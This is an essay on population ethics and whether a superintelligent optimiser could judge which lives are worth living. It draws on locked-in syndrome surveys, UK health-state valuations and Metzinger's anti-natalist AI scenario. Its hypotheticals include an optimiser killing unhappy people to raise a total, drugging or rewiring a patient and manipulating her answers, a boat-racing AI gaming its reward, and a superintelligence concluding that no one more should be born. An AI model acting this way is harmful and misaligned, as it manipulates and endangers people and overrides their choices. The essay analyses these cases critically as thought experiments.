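# Letting a superintelligent optimiser decide which lives are worth living

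## The question and the ways of handing it over

Philosophers call a life worth living when it is good on the whole for the one who lives it. People disagree about which lives are worth living, whether the world gets better when more such lives begin, and how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made these questions central to population ethics with a 1984 book. Four decades of work since then have produced rival answers, and proofs that each of them requires giving up some attractive principle.

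Could a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, settle which lives are worth living by working out an answer and acting on it? Writers on the subject usually picture such a system as an optimiser, which picks whichever available action scores highest by its goal. A powerful optimiser would affect how many beings exist and how they fare even if nobody had asked it to think about ethics.

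### Three disagreements

Two doctors could disagree in several ways about the life of a man who has chronic pain, writes books and has a few close friends. They may disagree about how many hours a day he hurts, which is a question of fact. They may agree on the hours but disagree about whether a finished book does him any good beyond the pleasure he takes in it. This is a disagreement about welfare theory, an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. They may also disagree about how much pain makes a life bad, which is a disagreement about the theory's zero level, the point on the scale that separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. Even if they agree on all of this, they may disagree about whether it would be good for the world to contain another person just like him. That question belongs to population axiology, which looks for a rule to rank outcomes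 in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist.

A superintelligence would presumably be very good at establishing facts, but facts alone tell us little about which lives are worth living. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that nobody can work out what ought to happen just by studying what does happen. This includes studying what people choose and already believe, since they could be mistaken.

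### What makes a life go well

The usual sorting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry follows, has three kinds of welfare theory.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count towards welfare. In Jeremy Bentham's version, you measure each experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is, then add up the pleasures and subtract the pains. A barely sentient oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would then have a better life than a fulfilled human being if the oyster lived long enough. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a different objection. The machine gives you whatever experiences you would most value, and you never learn that they are fake, but many people think that plugging in would be a mistake. Hedonists can answer that this reaction is a useful habit of mind but poor evidence about welfare. Either way, a system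 with a hedonist goal would have no reason not to build the machine.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel anything when they get it. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. If we simply count satisfied desires, addiction to this drug improves your life. To avoid this result, defenders give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or look to what a person would want with full information. The informed version faces an objection from John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. It also raises a problem for any machine meant to work from idealised wishes. If someone would want a thing only after learning more, giving it to them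 now satisfies no desire they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that a theory which still counts the gift as a benefit is no longer a desire theory.

An objective list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Critics call this élitist. Some defenders soften the theory by saying that an item on the list benefits you only when you also enjoy it or want it. The only method on offer for deciding what goes on the list is reflective judgement, which hedonists and desire theorists also use to defend their shorter lists.

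### Where zero lies

Even if everyone agreed on a welfare theory that told them which of two lives is better, they would still face the surprisingly difficult question of whether either is worth living. Parfit described a good life as "better than nothing". Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, asks what the "nothing" is. The phrase makes sense for the last months of a life, because one can compare the life with those months to the life without them. For a whole life, there is no earlier part to use as the baseline.

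Brown goes through the usual repairs. One is to compare the life with never existing, which requires the contested claim that not existing can be better or worse for somebody. Another is to check whether the life holds more good than bad. This is a problem if, as some hedonists think, a unit of pain is twice as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then scores −4, and a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain scores −3. The first life counts as good because it has more pleasure than pain, and the second counts as bad, even though the first is worse. A third repair is to compare each life with an empty one, such as a lifelong coma. This works even if pain counts double, but it fails for anyone who thinks that a life without any pleasure is already bad.

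Some philosophers would drop the concept of a life worth living. *Eliminating ‘life worth living’ (2017)* argues that it is too ambiguous to support judgements about anybody's life. But a rule that adds up welfare across populations of different sizes needs a zero point, and the choice affects the totals. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, gives the example of a person who would live another 30 years at a wellbeing of 7 out of 10. If the zero point is 5, saving that life is worth 2 × 30 = 60 points. If it is 2, saving the life is worth 5 × 30 = 150, although, in the institute's words, "no fact of the matter has changed". A higher zero point favours improving lives over saving them. In the case of severe paralysis, the issue is whether the person living the life or an observer gets to set the zero point.

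### Adding lives together

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view by that sum divided by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that amount. Person-affecting views deny that happy lives are worth adding for their own sake. In *Population axiology*, Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for them: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

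The common intuition is that we must not create people who will be miserable, but we need not create people who will be happy. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry.

Now let 120 lives be about to begin, 100 of them at +10 and 20 at −30.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 × 10 − 20 × 30 | +400 |
| Average view | 400 ÷ 120 | about +3.3 |
| Critical level of 5 | 100 × 5 − 20 × 35 | −200 |
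| Suffering counts double | 1,000 − 2 × 600 | −200 |
| Person-affecting view with the Asymmetry | 0 − 600 | −600 |

We could not choose between these rules by learning more about the 120 lives. The scores of +10 and −30 already account for every fact that is relevant under the welfare theory, and the rules give different answers about whether the lives should begin when applied to those same scores.

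The doubling in the table applies to whole lives below zero. If one doubles the pain inside each life instead, the happy hundred may fall below zero too: a life at +10 that consists of 40 units of pleasure and 30 of pain drops to −20. The table's average of +3.3 means little until one knows who else exists. Adding the 120 lives would raise the average of a world at +2 but lower that of a world at +6. In effect, a new life must be above the existing average to count as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a broader result of this kind, that with a large enough background population, many views that do not simply add up lives agree with one that does.

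Each rule also has implications that are hard to accept. The total view implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that some vast population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better than the hundred people at +10. The average view avoids this but has an arguably worse implication. Adding one person at −30 to the hundred lowers the average to 9.6, while adding twenty people at +3 lowers it to 8.8, so the average view ranks adding the one in misery above adding the twenty whose lives are worth living. A critical level of 5 gives the same ranking, because the one person contributes −35 and the twenty together contribute −40.

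The central idea of person-affecting views is hard to state coherently. If adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then a world with an extra person at welfare +5 is as good as the original, and so is a world with the same person at +100. The two enlarged worlds are therefore equally good, which is absurd. John Broome made this argument, and Greaves thinks it defeats that version of the view. Counting only the people who exist now avoids the problem, but it makes a future of bliss for one set of unborn people no better than a future of hell for another set.

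Several authors have drawn up short lists of conditions that nearly everyone finds compelling at first sight, and proved for each list that no ranking can meet all its conditions. Even a better philosopher could not find a rule that meets them all. Greaves concludes that choosing an axiology is choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. These proofs don't rule out a right answer. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and try to explain away the revulsion as a bias, and a superintelligence might do this far better than they have. But it would be winning an argument about which intuitions to trust, and someone who still found the conclusion repugnant would not be making a mistake about the 120 lives.

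Hedging does not avoid the choice either. One can give each axiology a probability, multiply its verdict by that probability and add the results. With only the total view and the critical level of 5 in play, and a unit of value worth the same on both, the 120 lives should begin if the total view has a probability above one third. If the average view is included, the number of lives starts to matter, because a thousand times as many lives raises the total to 400,000 but leaves the average at 3.3. A superintelligence with a galaxy to fill would be dealing with very large numbers of lives, and Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this method pushes towards the total and critical-level views as the number of lives grows, even for someone who thinks those views are probably false.

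### Three ways to hand the question over

The most direct way is to give the system a fixed goal. Somebody chooses the welfare theory, the zero point and the axiology, and writes them in. Those choices settle the question of the 120 lives, and the system only measures and plans. The goal may also be specified wrongly. Gabriel recalls an AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which found that it could keep scoring by going in circles and never finished the race. He also suspects that the tools are not neutral. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which is probably easier to fit to a moral theory that also maximises something than to one built on rights.

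The system could instead follow people's present preferences or orders. This has the advantage that nobody has to write down a theory of welfare. But the same behaviour is compatible with many different sets of preferences, so a system that infers preferences from behaviour has to assume a lot about how rational people are. Gabriel also cites Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be reconciled to it more easily than someone raised in comfort. A system that relied on that person's preferences would underestimate how bad their life is. If the 120 people do not exist yet, they cannot be asked, and animals do not give orders, so whoever can be consulted decides for them.

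The remaining way is to give the system an indirect instruction that tells it how to find out what to value, rather than what to value. This approach is known as "indirect normativity". *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about superintelligence, describes it as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which the AI does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. An indirect instruction leaves more open than a fixed goal does, but it still has to specify whose wishes to extrapolate and what happens when the extrapolated wishes conflict. One commenter on the post doubted that any extrapolation would settle the disagreement between people who want as many children as possible, people who want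 a pristine environment and people who want to live as long as they can.

These ways of handing over the question can be combined. *Position* (2026) proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even humanity's idealised wishes could not override. Such standards would stop a machine from lying to people about which lives are worth living, but they would not change the −200 or the +400.

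### Advising and acting

All three ways can produce a system that reports its answer or one that carries it out. Bostrom calls a machine confined to answering questions an oracle. If an oracle reports that the 120 lives should begin, people can ask which rule it used, try another, and do nothing for a year. If an optimiser reaches the same conclusion and acts, the 120 people will exist, and no one can undo that if the critical-level view turns out to be better. The opposite error, preventing a population or ending a species, is just as permanent.

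An optimiser that can act can also change the beings whose lives it judges. On a desire theory, a life at −30 improves if the person gets what they want, and just as much if they come to want what they already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* deals with cases like this, where the preferences a system is meant to serve change over time and the system itself can change them. An adviser can also influence people by persuading them, but only through their own judgement.

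Small details of the goal matter here. Population axiologists count everyone who ever lives, so killing the twenty people at −30 would not remove them from the sum. An optimiser whose goal covered only people alive at the moment could raise the total from +400 to +1,000 by killing them.

The distinction between adviser and actor may not last long. Gabriel notes that systems working at superhuman speed may be too fast for people to direct step by step, which is a reason to let them act by default. Bostrom worried about advisers too. According to a reader's comment under *Superintelligence 16*, a later post from the same reading group, he argued that a strong enough search for answers is more or less a goal, so a mere tool would turn out to be much like an agent.

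## People living with severe paralysis, and whose judgement counts

Doctors, relatives and health services already judge whether particular lives are worth living. For people with locked-in syndrome, we can compare those judgements with what the patients report. They are conscious but cannot speak or move their limbs, most often because of a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form, they communicate in code by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Once their condition is stable, more than 80% survive for at least ten years.

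### What the patients report

*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked 168 locked-in members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5 to +5. A rating of +5 meant life was as good as the best period they remembered from before the paralysis, and −5 meant it was as bad as their worst period ever. Of the 65 people whose answers were complete enough to use, 47 gave a rating of 0 or above, which the survey counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4.

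Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it, and French law did not allow it. So at least eight of the 18 unhappy patients answered without expressing that wish, and a rating below zero on this scale does not mean that a person thinks they would be better off dead. Overall, 58% did not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and even among the happy patients only half wanted to be revived. These answers are harder to interpret because the questionnaire did not ask for reasons, and a person might like their present life but still fear the condition a cardiac arrest would leave them in.

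The survey's main weakness is its missing responses. Seventy-seven people never replied, and another 26 left out ratings that the analysis needed. Those 26 had less education and more pain than the people in the sample. The share of happy patients could be anywhere from 28% (47 of 168), if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone missing was happy. Members of an association may also be less isolated than other patients. About half of the sample had recovered some speech, and 70% had recovered some limb movement. Each patient answered with a helper they depended on, which may have discouraged complaints. Bruno and colleagues think that most of these biases made the patients look happier than locked-in people in general.

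*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) later found similar results. According to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life between 2007 and 2013, and their degree of handicap at the start did not correlate with their quality of life at the end. But a follow-up like this still can't include second answers from patients who died in between. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of the 51 participants reported pain, and most of those 25 did not tell clinical staff about it. A system that learned about these patients from their medical records would therefore miss much of their pain.

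Outsiders tend to underestimate the quality of life of people with severe paralysis. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a literature review, reports that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports that 86% of people paralysed by high spinal injuries rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of their emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected that of such a life. The campaign group Not Dead Yet, which opposes assisted suicide, compiled those figures and presumably picked striking ones.

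### The disability paradox

*The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) gave the gap its name and drew on interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

One explanation is adaptation, in which people give up goals they can no longer reach and come to care more about things they can still have. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients adapted in this way, and that the unhappy ones could not let go of the needs and values of their earlier lives. Patients who had been locked in for longer were more often happy, which is consistent with adaptation, but the same pattern would appear if unhappy patients died sooner.

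Another explanation is that the patients' lives are no better than outsiders think and the patients are using the numbers differently. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, describe two people who give the same score to different levels of wellbeing because one scores more generously. A paralysed person might rate their life an 8 by comparison with other paralysed people. Bruno and colleagues tried to prevent this by defining the ends of their scale by the patient's own memories. But people with paralysed legs may remember their past as happier than it was, which would make the present look worse.

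The outsiders may also be the ones who are mistaken. People imagining paralysis may think of the terrible first weeks and overlook an ordinary day eight years later. Some writers on disability take patients' reports at face value and deny that there is a paradox to explain. The same reports could instead reflect what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved tendency to prolong one's life even against one's own interest.

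Better data could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could follow patients from the first month and record who dies, which goals each one drops and what they feel hour by hour. A superintelligence might be able to do this for every patient alive. But even if it showed that adaptation explains everything, one person could conclude that the patients' lives had improved, and another that their standards had fallen, as Amartya Sen feared happens to people who grow up with little hope. Even though they agreed about what happened to the patients, they would disagree about whether giving up a goal makes up for not reaching it.

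Doctors have to decide which of a patient's judgements to follow. Bruno and colleagues recommend that newly locked-in patients who ask to die wait until their wellbeing has settled, which may take a year, because they have a good chance of becoming happy again. This seems humane, but it gives the patient's later judgement priority over their present one, which assumes that people judge better after they have adapted.

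### Years of life that count as less than nothing

Health economists have assigned negative values to years of life for decades. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the institute measures benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, where one year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. These weights come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A "value set" turns each combination of answers into a number, where 0 means being dead.

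The numbers come from interviews that use a method called time trade-off. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for the latest British study. The interviewer describes a state of health, asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying, and asks how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of six gives the state a value of 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

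This does not work for a respondent who would rather die at once than live in that state. The interviewer then adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole twenty. A respondent who says four is willing to give up six healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state gets −0.6. The lowest possible value is −1.

Paul Dolan's *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997) used direct valuations of 42 health states to build the value set that British agencies relied on for most of the next three decades. The lowest value in that set is −0.594. Devlin and colleagues' *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018) proposed a set for England with a lowest value of −0.285. In that set, 5.1% of states were valued as worse than dead, compared with more than a third in Dolan's. NICE rejected it after independent reviewers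 criticised the data and the modelling. The new set, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), draws on interviews with 1,200 adults and has a lowest value of −0.567. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026).

The worst state is valued at −0.567, so keeping someone alive in it for ten years counts as a loss of 5.67 quality-adjusted life-years. Locked-in patients score at or near the bottom on mobility and self-care, however they feel about their lives. They are not automatically in the worst state, which also requires extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression.

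Official values for health states are based on the preferences of the general public. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Sick but satisfied*, note that many agencies recommend using public preferences over hypothetical states. Respondents imagine themselves in poor health, and most have presumably never experienced the states they value. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health-economics research organisation OHE, notes that mobility and self-care now carry less relative weight than in the 1990s, while anxiety and depression carry more. Changes in method may explain some of that shift. Whatever the cause, the official value of a year lived with paralysis can change even if nothing changes for paralysed people.

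Replacing the public's ratings with the patients' own has a disadvantage for patients. If a paralysed woman rates her life at 8 out of 10, a cure can add at most 2 points. If healthy people rate the same life below zero, a cure is worth more than a year of perfect health for each year that she lives. A high value for life with a disability strengthens the case for treatments that prolong that life, but weakens the case for those that relieve the disability.

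This effect can be large with the new British set, which gives most health states higher values and narrows the gaps between them. Extra years of life therefore count for more, and improvements in health count for less. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions with the new set. The measured benefit of cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average. For drugs that treat other conditions without prolonging life, the measured benefit fell by 37.5%, and the cost of each quality-adjusted life-year rose by 61.4%. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

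### Asking people where zero is

Time trade-off sets being dead at zero, and people judge how far above or below zero each state lies. In other surveys, people say at what point on a scale from 0 to 10 life stops being worth living. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight such estimates, with a mean of 2.82. The table gives five of them, some converted from a scale of 0 to 100.

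| What the survey asked | Respondents | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| How do policies that save people from non-existence compare with others? | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| What level is minimally acceptable for living an extra year? | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

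The wording of the question seems to matter a lot, since the answers of 1.26 and 5.30 come from the same pilot study, by Samuelsson and colleagues. Its respondents evidently thought a person could be quite dissatisfied with life and still have reason to go on living. Most of the samples are small, and some of the scales mix satisfaction with pain and pleasure, so the exact figures are unreliable.

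A larger survey would give a more precise average, but how to interpret it would still depend on a theory of welfare. Dupret and Plant point out that a hedonist should put the zero point where happiness and unhappiness balance, which is plausibly 5 on a happiness scale. Respondents who put it at 2 on a satisfaction scale would then be giving evidence about the zero point at best, and they could be wrong. If a good life is instead one that the person living it judges to be good, each person may be entitled to set their own zero point, in which case an average of strangers' answers would be wrong for almost everyone.

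If a score below 5 means a life is bad, prolonging the lives of the many people who report less than 5 would do harm. If the threshold is 0 instead, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0.

### One patient under four theories

An imaginary patient has had locked-in syndrome for eight years and is awake for 16 hours a day. For six of those hours she is mildly content, scored at +1 an hour, while her daughter visits or she dictates a memoir with her eyes. Seven hours are neutral. For the other three she has cramps that nobody has managed to treat, scored at −3 an hour. Her daily balance is 6 − 9 = −3. When asked, she rates her life as a whole 8 out of 10.

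An 8 is above every estimate of the zero level that Dupret and Plant collected, so moving the zero level will not reconcile these numbers. An optimiser deciding whether her life is worth living would need to know which number to use.

A system with a hedonist goal would measure how she feels through the day, either by asking her at many different moments or by inferring her feelings from her nervous system. Her 8 out of 10 would be evidence only so far as it helped to predict those feelings. The result depends heavily on scoring an hour of cramp at −3. If that hour were only twice as bad as an hour with her daughter is good, her day would balance at zero, and only she has experienced both. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* argues that a patient whose moments are broadly pleasant has at least an acceptable quality of life even if their overall satisfaction is low. By the same reasoning,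 a hedonist would judge this patient's quality of life to be poor if her moments were broadly unpleasant, despite her 8 out of 10.

The system could raise her score by treating the cramps, which everyone would welcome. It could also give her a drug that held her at +1 for all 16 hours, for a daily score of +16, and her score would not fall if the drug left her too vague to recognise her daughter or finish the memoir. If the system could do neither, a painless death would raise her score from −3 to 0.

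If the system's goal were based on a desire theory, it would have to ask her what she wants, but it would first need to decide whether to count her present desires or the ones she had before her stroke. Suppose that before the stroke she had ten serious ambitions, eight of which are now impossible. Today she has five, and four of them are going well. Her life is going well if the system counts her present desires, but very badly if it counts her former ones. She may also have signed a statement years ago that she would never want to live like this.

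The easiest way to improve her score would be to change what she wants. The system could talk her out of the fifth ambition, or give her new wants that are easy to satisfy, as Parfit's imagined drug does each morning. It would then be doing deliberately, perhaps in an afternoon, something close to what adaptation did over eight years. A designer could tell it to count only the wants she had before it intervened. But if the system had been with her from the first day, that rule would judge her life by the ambitions she had when she was healthy and treat her recovery of spirits as worthless.

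On an objective list theory, whoever wrote the list has already decided what matters, and the system would check her life against it. The system would need to ask her for information, but not for her opinion of the list. She has close relationships and is writing a book, but has little freedom of movement. The French survey includes some facts of this kind: 82% of the patients were comfortable with their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important.

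This makes her score harder to raise by tampering with her feelings, because enjoying an empty day adds no friendship or knowledge. But the system could still change what she wants. If philosophy is on the list and bores her, the system could make her crave it. Under the softer version of the theory, a listed good counts only if she enjoys or wants it, so the system has another reason to alter her until she does.

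Finally, the system could ask her one question and let her answer settle the matter. This is appealing because so much evidence shows that outsiders guess wrong. But Samuelsson and colleagues point to research showing that the order and phrasing of questions can change answers substantially, and she gives hers through a helper. A system that had to maximise the number she gives could, without lying, ask just after her daughter's visit, tell her every morning about patients who are worse off, or persuade her that complaining is ungrateful. It could also alter her brain so that she always answered 10.

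A ban on changing her feelings or wants would also prevent pain treatment, which changes feelings, and good rehabilitation, which changes wants. Requiring her consent in advance looks better, because it would stop the drug and the brain surgery if she refused them. But a newly paralysed patient might also refuse the year of care after which many patients are glad to be alive, which is why Bruno and colleagues recommend waiting that year. Asking for her approval afterwards is no safeguard, because a system able to alter her wants could make sure that she approved.

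### Hedging across theories

If nobody knows which welfare theory is right, an optimiser could weight each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is right, then pick the action with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected value. The optimiser could use the same method for population axiologies.

Some decisions are easy on this approach. Treating the cramps improves her day, gives her something she wants, and probably raises her rating. It also deprives her of nothing on any plausible list of goods. Because treatment is better on every theory, the decision doesn't depend on how probable each theory is.

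Suppose that she needs a ventilator to live another year, and that nothing else about her life would change. Under hedonism, the year is worth 365 × −3 = −1,095. If she puts her own zero at 3, the year is worth 8 − 3 = +5 by her verdict. If the system gives each theory a probability of one half, the expected value is −545, and it withholds the ventilator. But it could just as well have recorded her average feeling per waking hour, which is about −0.19. The expected value would then be about +2.4, and she would get the ventilator, although her life, the theories and the probabilities are the same.

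The calculation lacks a way to convert between satisfaction and hourly feeling. Let one point of satisfaction for one year be worth *k* units of hourly feeling. With equal probabilities, the system should provide the ventilator if 5*k* is greater than 1,095, which means *k* must be above 219. If the system is 90% confident in her own verdict, *k* needs to be only about 24. Neither theory supplies a value for *k*, because hedonism gives satisfaction no weight apart from the feelings that come with it, and the other theory gives an hour of cramp no separate weight. The same problem was easier to overlook when the system was hedging between rules for adding lives together, because the total and critical-level views start from the same welfare scores.

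One might set the exchange rate using a case where the theories agree. Suppose that curing her cramps would add 9 units of feeling a day, or 3,285 a year, and raise her rating by half a point. If this benefit is equal on both theories, a point of satisfaction is worth 6,570 units, and she should have the ventilator. Now suppose that a weekly visit from an old friend would add 2 units each time, or 104 a year, and raise her rating by a full point. If that benefit is equal on both theories, a point is worth only 104 units, and she should not have the ventilator. Both comparisons seem reasonable, so somebody would have to choose between them.

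The system could avoid exchange rates between theories by following whichever theory is most probable. The patient would then die if the probability of hedonism rose from 49% to 51%, however much she would lose according to the other theory.

A more promising repair is to rescale each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, which puts the same amount at stake under each theory. If the only options are the ventilator and a painless death, and hedonism has a 60% probability, death scores 0.6 and the ventilator 0.4. But an optimiser could also offer the drug that holds her at +1 all day. She says now that she would rate such a life at 1 out of 10, which is 2 points below her zero.

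| Option | Hedonism, per day | Her present verdict | Hedonism, rescaled | Verdict, rescaled | Expected value at 60% hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year on the ventilator | −3 | +5 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Painless death | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| A year on the ventilator and the drug | +16 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Once the drug is available, life on the ventilator ranks above death, although neither has changed. But the system would give her the drug, the option she likes least. A system better at generating options would find more extreme ones, and each new extreme could stretch the scales again and reorder the existing options.

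## Metzinger's superintelligence that opposes new births

Each system that might have judged the paralysed patient's life used a theory of welfare that somebody had chosen for it. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that starts from values people already hold, understands them better than people do, and concludes that it would be best if no more people came into existence. Anti-natalism, the view that bringing new beings into existence is wrong or bad, has a long history in philosophy but few followers. Metzinger asks how we would argue against this view if it came from a machine whose moral judgement we had accepted as better than our own.

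### The argument

Metzinger tells a story, but its reasoning can be laid out in six steps:

1. The superintelligence reasons about ethics better than people do, and it fully respects our interests and the values we gave it.
2. Conscious creatures suffer more than they are able to notice, and almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance over its life.
3. Suffering is not the mirror image of joy. It comes with an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, and our values, properly understood, rank preventing it above producing happiness.
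4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So not existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. People cannot see this because of their existence bias.

The story breaks off when the system "decides to act benevolently". Later in the essay, Metzinger imagines it trying to persuade us gently and predicts that humanity would declare war on it.

Metzinger presents the scenario as a tool for thinking and does not estimate its probability. Nobody in it has specified the goal wrongly, unlike in the case of the boat-racing AI that went in circles. He notes that anti-natalists generally ask people to stop having children and do not call for killing anyone.

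Metzinger thinks sentences about what we ought to do are neither true nor false, so he is not a moral realist. The system is an authority on ethics only in the sense that it knows our values better than we do and looks for the best way to make them consistent. This makes the first premise easier to believe, but it also limits the system's authority. Suppose a woman believes that relieving pain matters more than adding pleasure, that most lives contain a lot of pain, and that her daughter's birth was a good thing. If the system shows her that these beliefs conflict, she could give up any one of them, and the system would need a reason beyond consistency to tell her which.

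### Suffering that nobody notices

The second premise is a factual claim, and Metzinger admits it might be false. The locked-in patients who rated their lives highly seem to be evidence against it. But Metzinger thinks evolution built self-deception into every nervous system, so he would not accept such ratings at face value.

One form of self-deception would be fairly easy to detect. People may feel bad for much of the day and then forget most of those feelings when someone asks about their lives. A system could ask them how they feel at random moments and add up the answers. If the totals were negative for people who call their lives good, Metzinger's claim would look much stronger.

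It is much harder to show that people suffer without noticing it even at the time. The system would need a sign of suffering other than their reports, such as a pattern of brain activity. But it would have learned which pattern indicates pain from people who said they were in pain. If it found the same pattern in a man who said he felt fine, either he would be wrong about his own feelings or the pattern would be an unreliable sign of pain, and more brain scans would not obviously show which. Some hedonists would also deny that a pain he never feels as unpleasant could make his life worse.

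The result also depends on what counts as suffering, which for Metzinger includes frustrated preferences. A woman waiting for a bus on a sunny morning has an unmet want until the bus comes. If every such want counts, most waking moments contain some suffering, including most of the pleasant ones.

### Why urgency is not the same as importance

The third premise combines a factual claim with a value judgement. The factual claim, that pain feels more urgent than pleasure, is plausible, and better psychology could tell us how much more urgent. The value judgement is that preventing suffering therefore ranks above producing happiness. A father will deal with his son's nosebleed before he thinks about the boy's education, but he doesn't believe the nosebleed matters more.

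Metzinger also appeals to the common intuition that helping someone who suffers is more urgent than making a happy person happier. But this intuition concerns people who already exist. Someone can give priority to a sick child over a healthy one without thinking that the healthy child should never have been born.

The extra weight given to suffering can matter more than the facts. Doubling the weight of pain changed the balance of the life with 40 units of pleasure and 30 of pain from +10 to −20. That balance turns negative once pain counts for more than one and a third times as much as pleasure.

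Metzinger leaves open whether the system would give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority. If the priority is absolute, no amount of joy can make up for any suffering, so a single bad hour in eighty years would be enough for the system to oppose a birth. This version of the argument is the most controversial, but it needs the least evidence because it doesn't depend on whether most lives contain more suffering than joy. If the priority is relative, the conclusion depends on how much weight suffering gets and how much people suffer.

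### Changing our brains instead

In an alternative that Metzinger calls "Scenario 2", the superintelligence helps us change our brains until our lives have a positive balance, or until we no longer experience the world in terms of pleasure and pain. Meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might help. He adds that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

If this is possible, the argument against new births applies only to people with brains like ours. But a system that aims only to minimise suffering would still have a reason to prefer an empty world. Suppose eight billion people have altered brains, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of suffering for an hour. That makes 8,000 expected hours of suffering a year, compared with none if nobody exists. Suppose the system also gives an hour of joy a thousandth of the weight of an hour of suffering.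 If each person has one joyful hour a day, their joy in a year counts for as much as 2.9 billion hours of suffering, and the system strongly prefers the altered people. The choice between Metzinger's two scenarios can therefore depend on whether the system gives joy a very small weight or none.

The second scenario has the same problem as the drug that would have kept the paralysed patient content all day. She did not want the drug, and many people would not want to become selfless or permanently calm. Metzinger thinks humanity would probably go to war over this scenario too.

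### Benatar's asymmetry

The fourth premise, that nobody can suffer from not existing, is true by definition. But nobody can enjoy not existing either, so the premise alone gives no reason to prefer an empty world. To reach its conclusion, Metzinger's machine also has to make the value judgement that the absence of suffering counts in favour of not existing while the absence of joy does not count against it.

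The South African philosopher David Benatar defends a judgement of this kind in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

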